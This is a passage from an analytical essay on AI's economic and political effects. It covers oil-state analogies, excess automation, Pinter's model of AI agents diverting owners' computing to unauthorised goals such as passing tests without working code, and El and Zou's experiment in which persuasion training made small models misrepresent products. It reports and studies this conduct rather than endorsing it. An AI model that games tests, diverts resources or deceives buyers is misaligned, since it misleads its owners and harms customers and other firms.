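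Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if "oil producer" means a country with at least $500 of oil income per person. Oil still appears to harm democracy after 1980 when Andersen and Ross control for each country's fixed characteristics, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They estimate that an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984.

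Andersen and Ross's point about the missing comparison group is convincing. The explanation based on nationalisation is plausible, but they say they cannot prove it. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the wider research, Ross (2013) reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

Oil seems to do less harm to countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found no average effect on democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. But averages can hide bad cases such as Venezuela, which held competitive elections for decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro used control of its oil industry to help entrench their rule.

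If oil became harmful only when the money reached governments, it matters who would receive the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI systems or taxed them heavily would resemble an oil state after 1980. If a few companies kept most of the profits, the government would be more like that of an oil state in the 1950s, short of money and dependent on powerful firms.

### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

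One explanation for the effect of oil is that people who pay no tax watch government spending less closely. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested this in 356 neighbourhoods of a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a campaign to collect property tax covered a random selection of them. The campaign raised the proportion of people who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Since most residents still didn't pay, being asked to pay may have been enough to make some of them take part.

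The experiment studied people's first contact with formal taxation, and the effect might fade as they get used to paying, according to a commentary from ICTD, a research centre on taxation. Three-quarters of those who came to the meetings were men, so not everyone who paid gained an equal voice.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* describes games in which taxed players were 13% more likely than untaxed players to punish leaders. This may be because people hate to lose what they already have. *Accountability and taxation* describes another experiment, in which taxing people raised their demand for accountability when they had both earned the money through work and held it before paying the tax. If this result applies more widely, a government that gave everyone an AI dividend and then taxed some of it back might not create the same demand, because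 nobody would have earned the money.

But people may also care about public money that did not come from their taxes. In *Taxation without representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments in Ghana and Uganda. About half of the participants signed petitions and donated money to monitor government spending, whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* suggests that people in these countries feel they own all three kinds of revenue, and that many barely notice sales taxes. *Owning It* found that people demanded more of their government when they felt more strongly that its revenue belonged to them.

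These experiments measure what citizens demand, but governments can ignore those demands. Colombia provides some evidence on what governments do. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared towns that gained property tax revenue from updated land valuations with towns that gained oil royalties, and concluded that taxation leads to better government. Taxes probably help keep governments accountable, but a strong sense of ownership might partly replace them.

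### Kuwait, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Before Kuwait had oil, its ruling family relied on merchants for customs duties and loans. In 1938 the merchants used this leverage to win an elected council. The ruler dissolved it within months, when it tried to take control of the country's revenue. Oil exports began in 1946, and the money went directly to the ruler. Jill Crystal, whose study Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. The ruling family still had reasons to keep the merchants content, and helped them grow rich through state contracts and land purchases. Other citizens received free schools and hospitals and government jobs, and paid no income tax.

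Kuwaitis kept some influence through an elected parliament, which since 1963 has questioned ministers and blocked laws. But the emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024, the last time for up to four years. Kuwaiti citizens are a good example of people who live well but depend on a ruler who can do without their taxes.

Kuwait also complicates the claim that people have influence because their work is useful. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of its population and do most of the work in private firms. The economy depends on them, yet they cannot vote and the government can deport them. Useful work gives people little power if they have few rights and employers can easily replace them.

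Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor around 1970, and each then had the same autocrat for decades. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of the two:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
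| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same analogy with oil states but says that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty. The fall in child deaths is hard to reconcile with that claim. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt. In the 1960s and 1970s, the sultans were fighting rebels in the southern province of Dhofar, and clinics and schools were a way to win people over. Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, faced less pressure to share the oil money and kept it within a small circle.

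Drago and Laine give the Democratic Republic of the Congo as another example. It has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weaker evidence, because untapped minerals bring in no revenue and the country has suffered decades of war.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades when drillers found its first large oilfield in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a fund that invests abroad. By April 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, and citizens receive their share mainly through public services.

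Other countries may find this hard to copy. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, stressed that the country had working courts, an active press and little corruption before it had oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is more a test of good institutions than of how a government treats people it does not need. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its companies, hospitals and army rely on Norwegians' work. Income from its oil fund would not replace wages either, since the fund holds $300,000 per person and 3% of that is $9,000 a year.

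Alaska shares its oil money more directly. It became a state in 1959, and companies found its largest oilfield, Prudhoe Bay, in 1968. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an annual dividend from it. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no general sales tax. According to the simplest version of the rentier argument, Alaskans should therefore have stopped watching their government.

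Alaskans watch the dividend from their state's oil fund very closely. In 1999 more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But their resistance hasn't fully protected the dividend. When oil prices were low in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that politicians could decide how much to pay out each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

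Alaskans still have jobs, pay federal taxes and have the protection of federal courts. Their experience suggests that an equal payment can make voters care about public money they did not earn, as *Owning It* would predict. But legislators set the dividend each year, so its security depends on how much power voters have over them.

### Organisations that need fewer people

Governments that still depended on taxpayers could also become less accountable if AI reduced the number of people needed to run them. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) uses a distinction that became obvious during the COVID-19 pandemic, between "networkers", who could handle information for large organisations from home, and "caretakers", who had to go out and look after people, places or things. Networkers seemed luckier then, but AI could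 in principle learn any job that a person does entirely through the internet.

Earlier inventions led large organisations to need many more educated staff in the 20th century. Motors replaced muscle, but only people could interpret the information that the telegraph and telephone carried. Myerson thinks the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI replaces such staff, fewer people can direct larger companies and government departments.

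Myerson also worries that people will study less if intelligence earns them less. Firms already have a reason to prefer machines, since workers with new skills can ask for higher wages. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, which would make sense for a society that values educated citizens but not for a ruler who cared only about revenue.

Roger Myerson also wants to strengthen local political institutions. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025), he argues that local democracy holds national democracies together. His earlier work on federalism explains that a mayor who governs well can become a credible candidate for national office, which gives voters an alternative when national leaders fail them. Local government also gives people a way to resist large companies, as in the Ohio towns whose voters banned data centres in November 2026. But towns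 need their own revenue. If most taxable income came from a few AI companies, towns without such a company would depend on grants from the central government they were supposed to check.

How far staff numbers could fall is uncertain. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that AI can produce a bureaucracy without people. Myerson's argument requires much less than that. A ministry that kept a tenth of its staff would still be a human organisation, but it would have far fewer people who could question an order or tell a journalist about it.

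### Where AI differs from oil

Voters keep their votes whatever they earn. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet governments spend more on public pensions than on education, partly because older people vote in large numbers. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison because working people have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and would resent a government that abandoned the retired. Still, their case shows that a group can lose its economic usefulness without losing its political influence. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse, and they acknowledge in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutions and culture can resist economic incentives for a long time.

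AI income may also be easier to move than oil. An oilfield stays where it is, so a government can tax it heavily or seize it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that profits from AI will move across borders and notes that many countries have little AI infrastructure to tax or own. A country that lost its income tax revenue and could not tax foreign AI companies would not become a rentier state. Its government might want to help its people but have no money to do so. Countries with large AI companies would have more money, but might offer those companies favourable laws to keep them from leaving.

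Oil revenue can pay for police and officials, but governments still need people to do those jobs. AI could make policing and administration cheaper, and leave fewer people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* (Beraja, 2023) lists surveillance as one of the main ways governments can misuse AI. "AI-tocracy", a study by Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped to suppress later protests.

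Military technology has shifted power in this way before. Drago and Laine cite research on the Bronze Age, when metal for weapons was so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. Automated weapons could concentrate power again if a few people controlled them. With enough of them, Oman's sultan could have defeated the rebels in Dhofar without building clinics.

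## Whether competition would restrain firms and their AI agents

Economists published two models in 2026 that give reasons to doubt that markets would restrain firms and their AI agents. One concerns the idea that firms might stop automating before they ran out of customers, because most customers earn their money by working for other firms. The other concerns the idea that competition might restrain AI agents, because a firm whose agents waste its computers on useless tasks will earn less than its rivals. There is also some experimental evidence that competition can make AI systems less honest.

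### Why firms might automate more than suits them

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, describes a sector in which N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm pays a worker a wage w for each of its tasks. An AI system can do a task for c, which saves the firm s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so a firm that has automated a share α of its tasks must spend an extra kα to install AI for the next one, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

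Workers who lose their jobs buy less. If workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the wages they lose, each automated task costs the sector

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the installation cost and its own lost sales:

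s = kα + ℓ/N, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. As long as both answers lie between 0 and 1, the excess automation is the difference between them:

(s − ℓ/N)/k − (s − ℓ)/k = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist would not automate too much by this standard, because it would bear all of the lost sales itself. Excess automation grows with the number of firms, although people usually expect more competition to make firms behave better.

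Suppose the wage is $100 per task and AI costs 30% of that, so a firm saves $70 on each task it automates. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and other income replaces 30% of what they lose. Each automated task then reduces spending in the sector by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. With many firms, each one ignores almost all of this loss and automates 70/k of its tasks. That is twice the 35/k that would be best for the firms jointly, whatever the value of k. The table uses k = $100.

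| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Workers' income (100 before automation) | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or all acting together | 35% | 75.5 | +$6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 63.3 | +$4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | 54.5 | +$1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | 51 | $0 |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the owners' entire gain from automation, while workers lose almost half their income.

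Firms could see all this coming and still do it. Suppose two firms can install AI without any extra cost (k = 0), but AI costs $80 per task, so it saves only $20 and still costs the sector $35 in sales. Each firm's profit per task then changes as follows:

| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$17.50 |
| Firm automates | +$2.50 | −$15.00 |

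A firm is $2.50 better off if it automates, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore automate, and both end up $15 worse off than if neither had. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Better AI can end the dilemma without helping workers. In the earlier example, where AI costs $30, firms acting together would automate every task if k were $35 or less. Competing firms would do the same, so there would be no excess automation, but workers would lose 70% of their income. Firms' shared interest in having customers protects workers only while automation is still fairly expensive.

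### A tax on automation

Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N). With many firms in the example, the tax is $35. It cuts a firm's saving from $70 to $35, so the firm automates 35% of its tasks, as it would if all the firms decided together. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If this raised the share of lost income that workers recover from 30% to 60%, ℓ would fall to $20 and the tax could fall too.

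Other policies do less to limit automation because they barely change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales, but by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. Taxing profits fails for a similar reason. Giving workers a share of profits helps slightly. With seven firms, giving them all the profits would reduce automation from 65% to about 61%, but no firm would choose to do this on its own. If half of a large number of firms agreed to limit automation, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks while the others stayed at 70%, and each member would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

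A tax authority would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, which is hard when jobs are also changing. Payroll and purchasing records would help. Firms might also move their automated work abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges like those some governments apply to carbon.

The $35 tax maximises profits, but that calculation leaves out workers' preference for less automation. In the same example, a government that gave workers' income 30% of the weight and profits 70% would want firms to automate only 5% of their tasks.

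### Whether the lost spending really disappears

The model keeps each firm's output fixed, so when workers have less to spend, the price falls until other people buy what is left. Suppose workers and outside buyers each bought half of the output before automation. Workers would get 43% of it at 35% automation, the level that is best for the firms jointly, and 34% at the 70% that competition produces. Workers and owners both lose money from the excess automation, but outside buyers gain from the lower price. Falk and Tsoukalas describe the excess as a pure loss, but their calculation leaves out these buyers. The waste would be more serious in a real slump, when firms often cut production instead of prices.

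The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. This is an extreme assumption, and Falk and Tsoukalas relax it in an extension. If owners spend a fraction u of their profits there, N firms behave as if there were N(1 − u) + u of them. When u is a half, seven firms act like four and automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%. When there are very many firms, the owners' spending barely changes the result, and firms still automate 70%.

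The excess survives even if owners spend half of what they save, because harder tasks save less. A firm saves $70 by automating its easiest task, so its owners' spending replaces the whole $35 of lost sales. By the time a competitive firm has automated 70% of its tasks, installing AI for the next one costs $70, which uses up the saving. The owners then have nothing extra to spend, and the worker who lost the job still spends $35 less.

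The extension is less convincing about where the rest of the money goes. A firm that used to pay a worker $100 for that last task now pays $30 for AI and $70 for installation. The companies that receive this $100 have staff and owners, but in the model that money leaves the sector. This is reasonable for a chain of hairdressers, since an AI company's engineers will buy few of its haircuts, but much less so for a whole economy, where suppliers and owners spend or invest most of what they receive. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers buy less from every other sector. This is true only to the extent that the people who now get the money spend less of it than the workers did.

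A lack of customers is unlikely to stop automation for long. Firms need buyers, but those buyers don't have to be the workers they replaced. If owners and AI suppliers did most of the spending, firms could stay profitable by making what those buyers wanted.

Profits would be the best evidence. Cheaper production normally raises them, at least for a while, so falling profits during mass layoffs would suggest that firms were destroying their own market. The model predicts the worst results in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, rather than among the dominant technology companies. Layoffs alone prove little. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and gave AI as the reason, but one company's cuts hardly affect total spending. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that job losses are not yet large enough for their test.

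### How prices restrain AI agents

Firms could also lose control of the AI they install. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices would limit the damage. In his model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A, which the agent divides between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. The unauthorised task earns a "proxy score", an apparent achievement that the owner does not value. For example, a coding agent might look for ways to pass tests without writing software that works.

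The agent's objective combines profit with this score:

J = mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π(a) is the firm's profit when the agent does an amount a of useful work, and m is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep once it allows for the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. The weight on the score is ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops being rewarding. Unless it diverts nothing, the agent does best at the point where

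m × Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit lost by moving one more unit of capacity away from useful work, and the right side is the resulting gain in the score.

Prices affect the agents' choices through Π′(a), the profit a firm gains from one more unit of useful AI. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Because useful AI is scarcer and labour is cheaper, another unit of useful AI adds more to profit. In Pinter's main numerical example, halving the amount of useful AI reduces output and wages by 13% but raises the value of one more unit by 74%. This gives the agents a stronger reason to return capacity to useful work. If ψ is small enough, they divert nothing, even though their objective is partly wrong.

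This restraint has two weaknesses for the people in the economy. First, it works only because the agent's objective includes profit. An agent whose only objective was its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Market prices can therefore make a partly aligned agent behave better, but they can't replace alignment. Second, some of the restraint comes at workers' expense, since falling wages are part of what makes useful AI more profitable.

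Pinter finds that automation weakens the restraint further, because wages matter less when firms need fewer workers, but that agents may still divert less of their capacity. In one example, labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55% while the amount of AI stays the same. Output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%. The share of capacity that agents divert drops from 11.4% to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more valuable. Firms would probably respond by installing more AI, which could undo the improvement.

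### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Diverted capacity can harm other firms as well as the one that owns it. Pinter gives the example of a July 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his model, the probability of a disaster that hits every firm is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion across the economy and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the disaster happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so the expected fraction is m = 1 − q + ρq.

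A disaster destroys profits but doesn't change the agents' scores. When other agents divert more, a disaster becomes more likely, m falls, and useful work is worth less compared with the score, so each agent has a reason to divert more too. Honest work can sustain itself if nearly all agents do it, because profits are then safe and the work is worthwhile. Diversion can also sustain itself if most agents divert, because the profits from honest work will probably be lost anyway and an agent might as well pursue its score.

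Pinter illustrates this with an extreme case in which a disaster destroys 99% of income. This case has three equilibria, or levels of diversion at which the agents' expectations about one another are correct. The risk and output figures follow from his equations.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster (100 with no diversion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 |
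| 87% | 99% | 66 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable, because a small mistake in what agents expect would push them towards one of the other two. The objective, the technology and the amount of AI are the same in all three rows, so agents that divert 3% of capacity could also settle at 87%. A fairly small increase in the weight on the score, about 18%, would remove the good equilibrium and leave only the one with very high diversion.

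The feedback depends on Pinter's assumption that a disaster would hurt profits more than the agents' scores. If a disaster reduced both in the same proportion, the agents would have no extra reason to divert, although their diversion would still endanger other people. The assumption is plausible for an agent that gets credit for passing a test today and loses nothing if the company collapses next year. Developers could weaken the feedback by making rewards depend on later results.

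A careful firm can't protect itself from this risk, just as buying clean power doesn't protect people who live downwind of a coal plant. Firms therefore have too little reason to hold back. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit of AI capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. A tax on AI capacity could correct this, but it might need careful design. Pinter also constructs an economy with two industries, where expanding AI in one draws the other industry's agents back to useful work. Taxing AI only in the first industry would then make people worse off, although a small tax on both would still help them.

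Firms can reduce diversion by spending more on checking their AI agents' work. If every firm did so, however, useful production would expand and wages would rise, which would cancel part of the effect. Pinter finds that people reliably gain if firms pay for the extra checks by buying a little less AI.

In most of the model, each agent is too small to affect wages or the overall risk. In practice, many firms might rent their agents from the same few companies. An AI system that controlled the agents of a tenth of all firms would have more reason to do useful work, because it would have more to lose from a disaster. But it would also take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which would favour diversion. Pinter shows that either effect can be larger, so it is unclear whether more competition between providers would make agents safer.

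### Parameters supplied by language models

No one has measured how much capacity firms' agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked language models for estimates. He collected three responses from each of four models, made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. He asked each model to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year and estimate how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after a disaster.

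With the models' central estimates, his equations give one equilibrium in each of the 12 cases. Agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk increases diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

The low level of diversion came from the language models' estimates, so it is not a finding. In one response, diversion without shared risk was estimated at 2%, and the equations raised this to 2.011%. The exercise does show that if the true values are close to these estimates, the feedback from shared risk is weak and the economy is far from having a second, much worse equilibrium. It also makes the assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute.

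Several things count against treating the 12 responses as evidence about real agents. The language models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement means less than agreement among 12 independent experts would. They were also estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves. Pinter could not verify exactly which model versions produced the responses, and he chose some important values himself, including how quickly extra diversion stops raising the score.

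Some less optimistic responses put the chance of a disaster as high as 30% in their bad cases if agents diverted 10% of their capacity, or suggested that people might keep only a quarter of their income. Of the 36 scenarios the language models described, two led to disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values within one response's ranges that produces three equilibria, though the response had not proposed that combination. To find out which case is realistic, researchers would need to observe how much capacity agents divert and how this changes with prices and rewards.

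### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Agents in Pinter's model waste their owners' resources. But an agent can also serve its owner well at other people's expense, and competition may encourage this. El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest. Their paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the ancient god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone worse off.

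Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The models were instructed to stay faithful to these sources. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions and a simulated audience chose between them. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

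El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method trained a model to imitate the versions that most of the audience had preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Training a model for one job took only an hour or two on a single chip. The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

The trained models usually won slightly more than half the time. With text feedback, Llama won about 56% of sales contests and 55% of elections, and Qwen won about 58% of social media contests. Qwen barely improved at selling, winning 50.5% of contests.

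El and Zou used GPT-4o to check messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found some, before and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements with unsupported figures | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
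| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media posts with unsupported figures | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media posts that encourage unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

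Nine of the ten rates in the table went up, but most of the increases were small. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The largest increase, 189%, was in Qwen's unsupported figures on social media, and Llama's rate for the same behaviour fell by 29%.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The election figures likewise pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

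### What the simulated audiences leave out

El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, very close to the simulated result. Training on simulated customers can therefore make a model more persuasive to real ones. But the participants spent no money and never received a product, so they had no chance to discover a false claim and stop trusting the seller. The test also doesn't show that deception made the trained model's pitches more persuasive.

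The training may have made the models less careful in general, even when deception did not help them win. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its sales hardly improved. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training another model on randomly chosen pitches would have helped separate the effect of competition from the effect of training itself.

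Their definitions of harm are also rough. GPT-4o counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, so it would flag true figures taken from elsewhere and miss lies that contained no numbers. It identified populism by phrases such as "fight for the people", although some candidates mean these phrases and some voters want to hear them. El and Zou checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with most of them, but found that GPT-4o had missed several posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

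The results partly depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles that listed age, sex, education, income and whether a person lived in a city, the trained models won by at least as much on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The evidence linking competition to dishonesty is therefore strongest for sales.

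Human advertisers and politicians also exaggerate, and the experiment did not measure how often, so a model that misrepresents 2.6% of products might be more honest than the people it replaces. The models were also small and much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which may resist this pressure better or deceive more skilfully. The experiment gives good reason to expect that rewarding persuasion alone can reduce honesty, but it does not show how honest AI-run markets would be.

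### When competition helps people and when it hurts them

Competition serves buyers well when they can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere if they don't like it. The Kerala fishermen who phoned ahead to find the best price were selling sardines, which buyers can inspect before paying. The audiences in El and Zou's experiment saw only the pitches, so a seller could win them over by describing a better product, whether or not the seller supplied one.

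Whether competition discourages deception also depends on what happens to sellers who deceive people. Suppose two honest sellers each sell 50 units and make $10 on each. If one of them exaggerates and sells 56, it earns an extra $60. If one buyer in ten then returns the product, and each return costs the seller $15, the returns cost $84 and the seller would have earned more by being honest. If only one buyer in twenty returns it, the returns cost $42 and the seller gains $18 by exaggerating. The other seller now has a reason to exaggerate too. Once both do it, each sells 50 units again, pays $37.50 for returns, and earns less than when both were honest. They are in the same position as the two firms that automated.

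Easy refunds, reliable reviews and fines for false advertising all make deceiving buyers less profitable, even if buyers get no better at spotting deception. American law already forbids deceptive selling, whether a person or an AI system writes the pitch. AI may make such laws harder to enforce, because a firm that rewards its model only for sales can end up making false claims that nobody at the firm chose to make.

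Competition could restrain AI agents in a similar way if firms could see which ones did useful work. Pinter suggests that the freedom to switch between AI providers might discipline agents as effectively as prices do. For this to work, owners would need tests that the agents could not cheat on.

Even when buyers are well informed, competition alone does not protect people outside the transaction. A shopper comparing prices has no reason to choose the firm that laid off fewer people, or the one whose agents are less likely to damage other companies' computers, unless the shopper cares enough about the people affected to pay more. More competition makes this worse because it leaves firms less profit to spend on avoiding such harms voluntarily.

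Competition also can't restore the purchasing power people have lost. In the automation example with many firms, if workers originally bought half of the product, its price falls by about a quarter. But their income falls by almost half, so they can afford only about two-thirds as much of it as before.

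## AI agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

People harmed by a deal between others could, in principle, bargain with those making it. Neighbours could pay a noisy factory to be quiet, or charge it for permission to make noise. They seldom do, largely because organising them takes so much effort. If AI agents could do this work for almost nothing, markets might respond to many preferences they now miss. This is the most promising argument that AI would make economies more responsive.

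### Coase's argument

A Victorian doctor in London built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen, and found that the noise of the machinery kept him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued and won. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that the ruling need not have settled whether the machinery ran. The confectioner could still pay the doctor to put up with the noise, but only if the machinery was worth more to him than quiet was to the doctor. Had the confectioner won, the doctor would have had to pay for quiet, but the machinery would have run in the same circumstances, so the court really decided which of them would be richer.

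This reasoning assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs.

Suppose a factory's noise bothers 1,000 households. Each would pay $3 to be rid of it, and the factory could stop it for $2,000. Together the households would pay up to $3,000, so a deal could leave them $1,000 better off. But if it costs $2 to contact, persuade and collect from each household, the total is $4,000 and the deal isn't made. If AI agents do the same work for 10 cents a household, the total is $2,100 and each household ends up 90 cents better off.

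High negotiating costs can also prevent a deal that would let the noise continue. Suppose the households have a legal right to quiet, and stopping the noise would cost the factory $4,000. The factory would rather pay them a total of $3,000 to accept the noise, but negotiating costs of $2 per household raise its bill to $5,000, so it stops the noise.

| | Factory may make noise; stopping costs $2,000 | Households have a right to quiet; stopping costs $4,000 |
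|---|---|---|
| Outcome with the larger total benefit | Quiet | Noise, with compensation |
| Negotiation costs $2 per household | Noise | Quiet |
| Negotiation costs 10 cents per household | Quiet | Noise, with compensation |

When bargaining is expensive, people are stuck with whatever the law happens to say.

### What cheap agents could do

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consider what would happen if agents did most of the searching and haggling that people do now. An agent can read every review of a product, ask a hundred sellers for a price at once, and start negotiating for a holiday rental more than a year ahead. It can also keep bargaining for as long as computing is cheap, whereas people settle quickly because their time is valuable.

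Agents could also save people from their own mistakes. Many customers choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and many gym members pay for visits they never make. If agents chose based on how their owners actually behave, firms would earn less from such errors and more from products that people value. Agents could also ask questions that people are reluctant to ask. A job applicant may not want an employer to know that she asked about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, the employer learns nothing about her from the fact that her agent asked.

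Some markets match people instead of selling to the highest bidder. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for matching applicants with colleges so that no applicant and college would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It requires people to rank their options, which is impractical for someone choosing among thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out the ranking from a written description of the person's tastes.

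In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, applies the same idea to externalities. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma uses an agent to charge delivery trucks for driving down its street. Each truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour, while a neighbour in labour can travel through without paying. In another, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately agree on a joint price for accepting the increase. People living downwind of a steel mill now have no such influence unless a court or a government helps them.

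### Why the neighbours might still not agree

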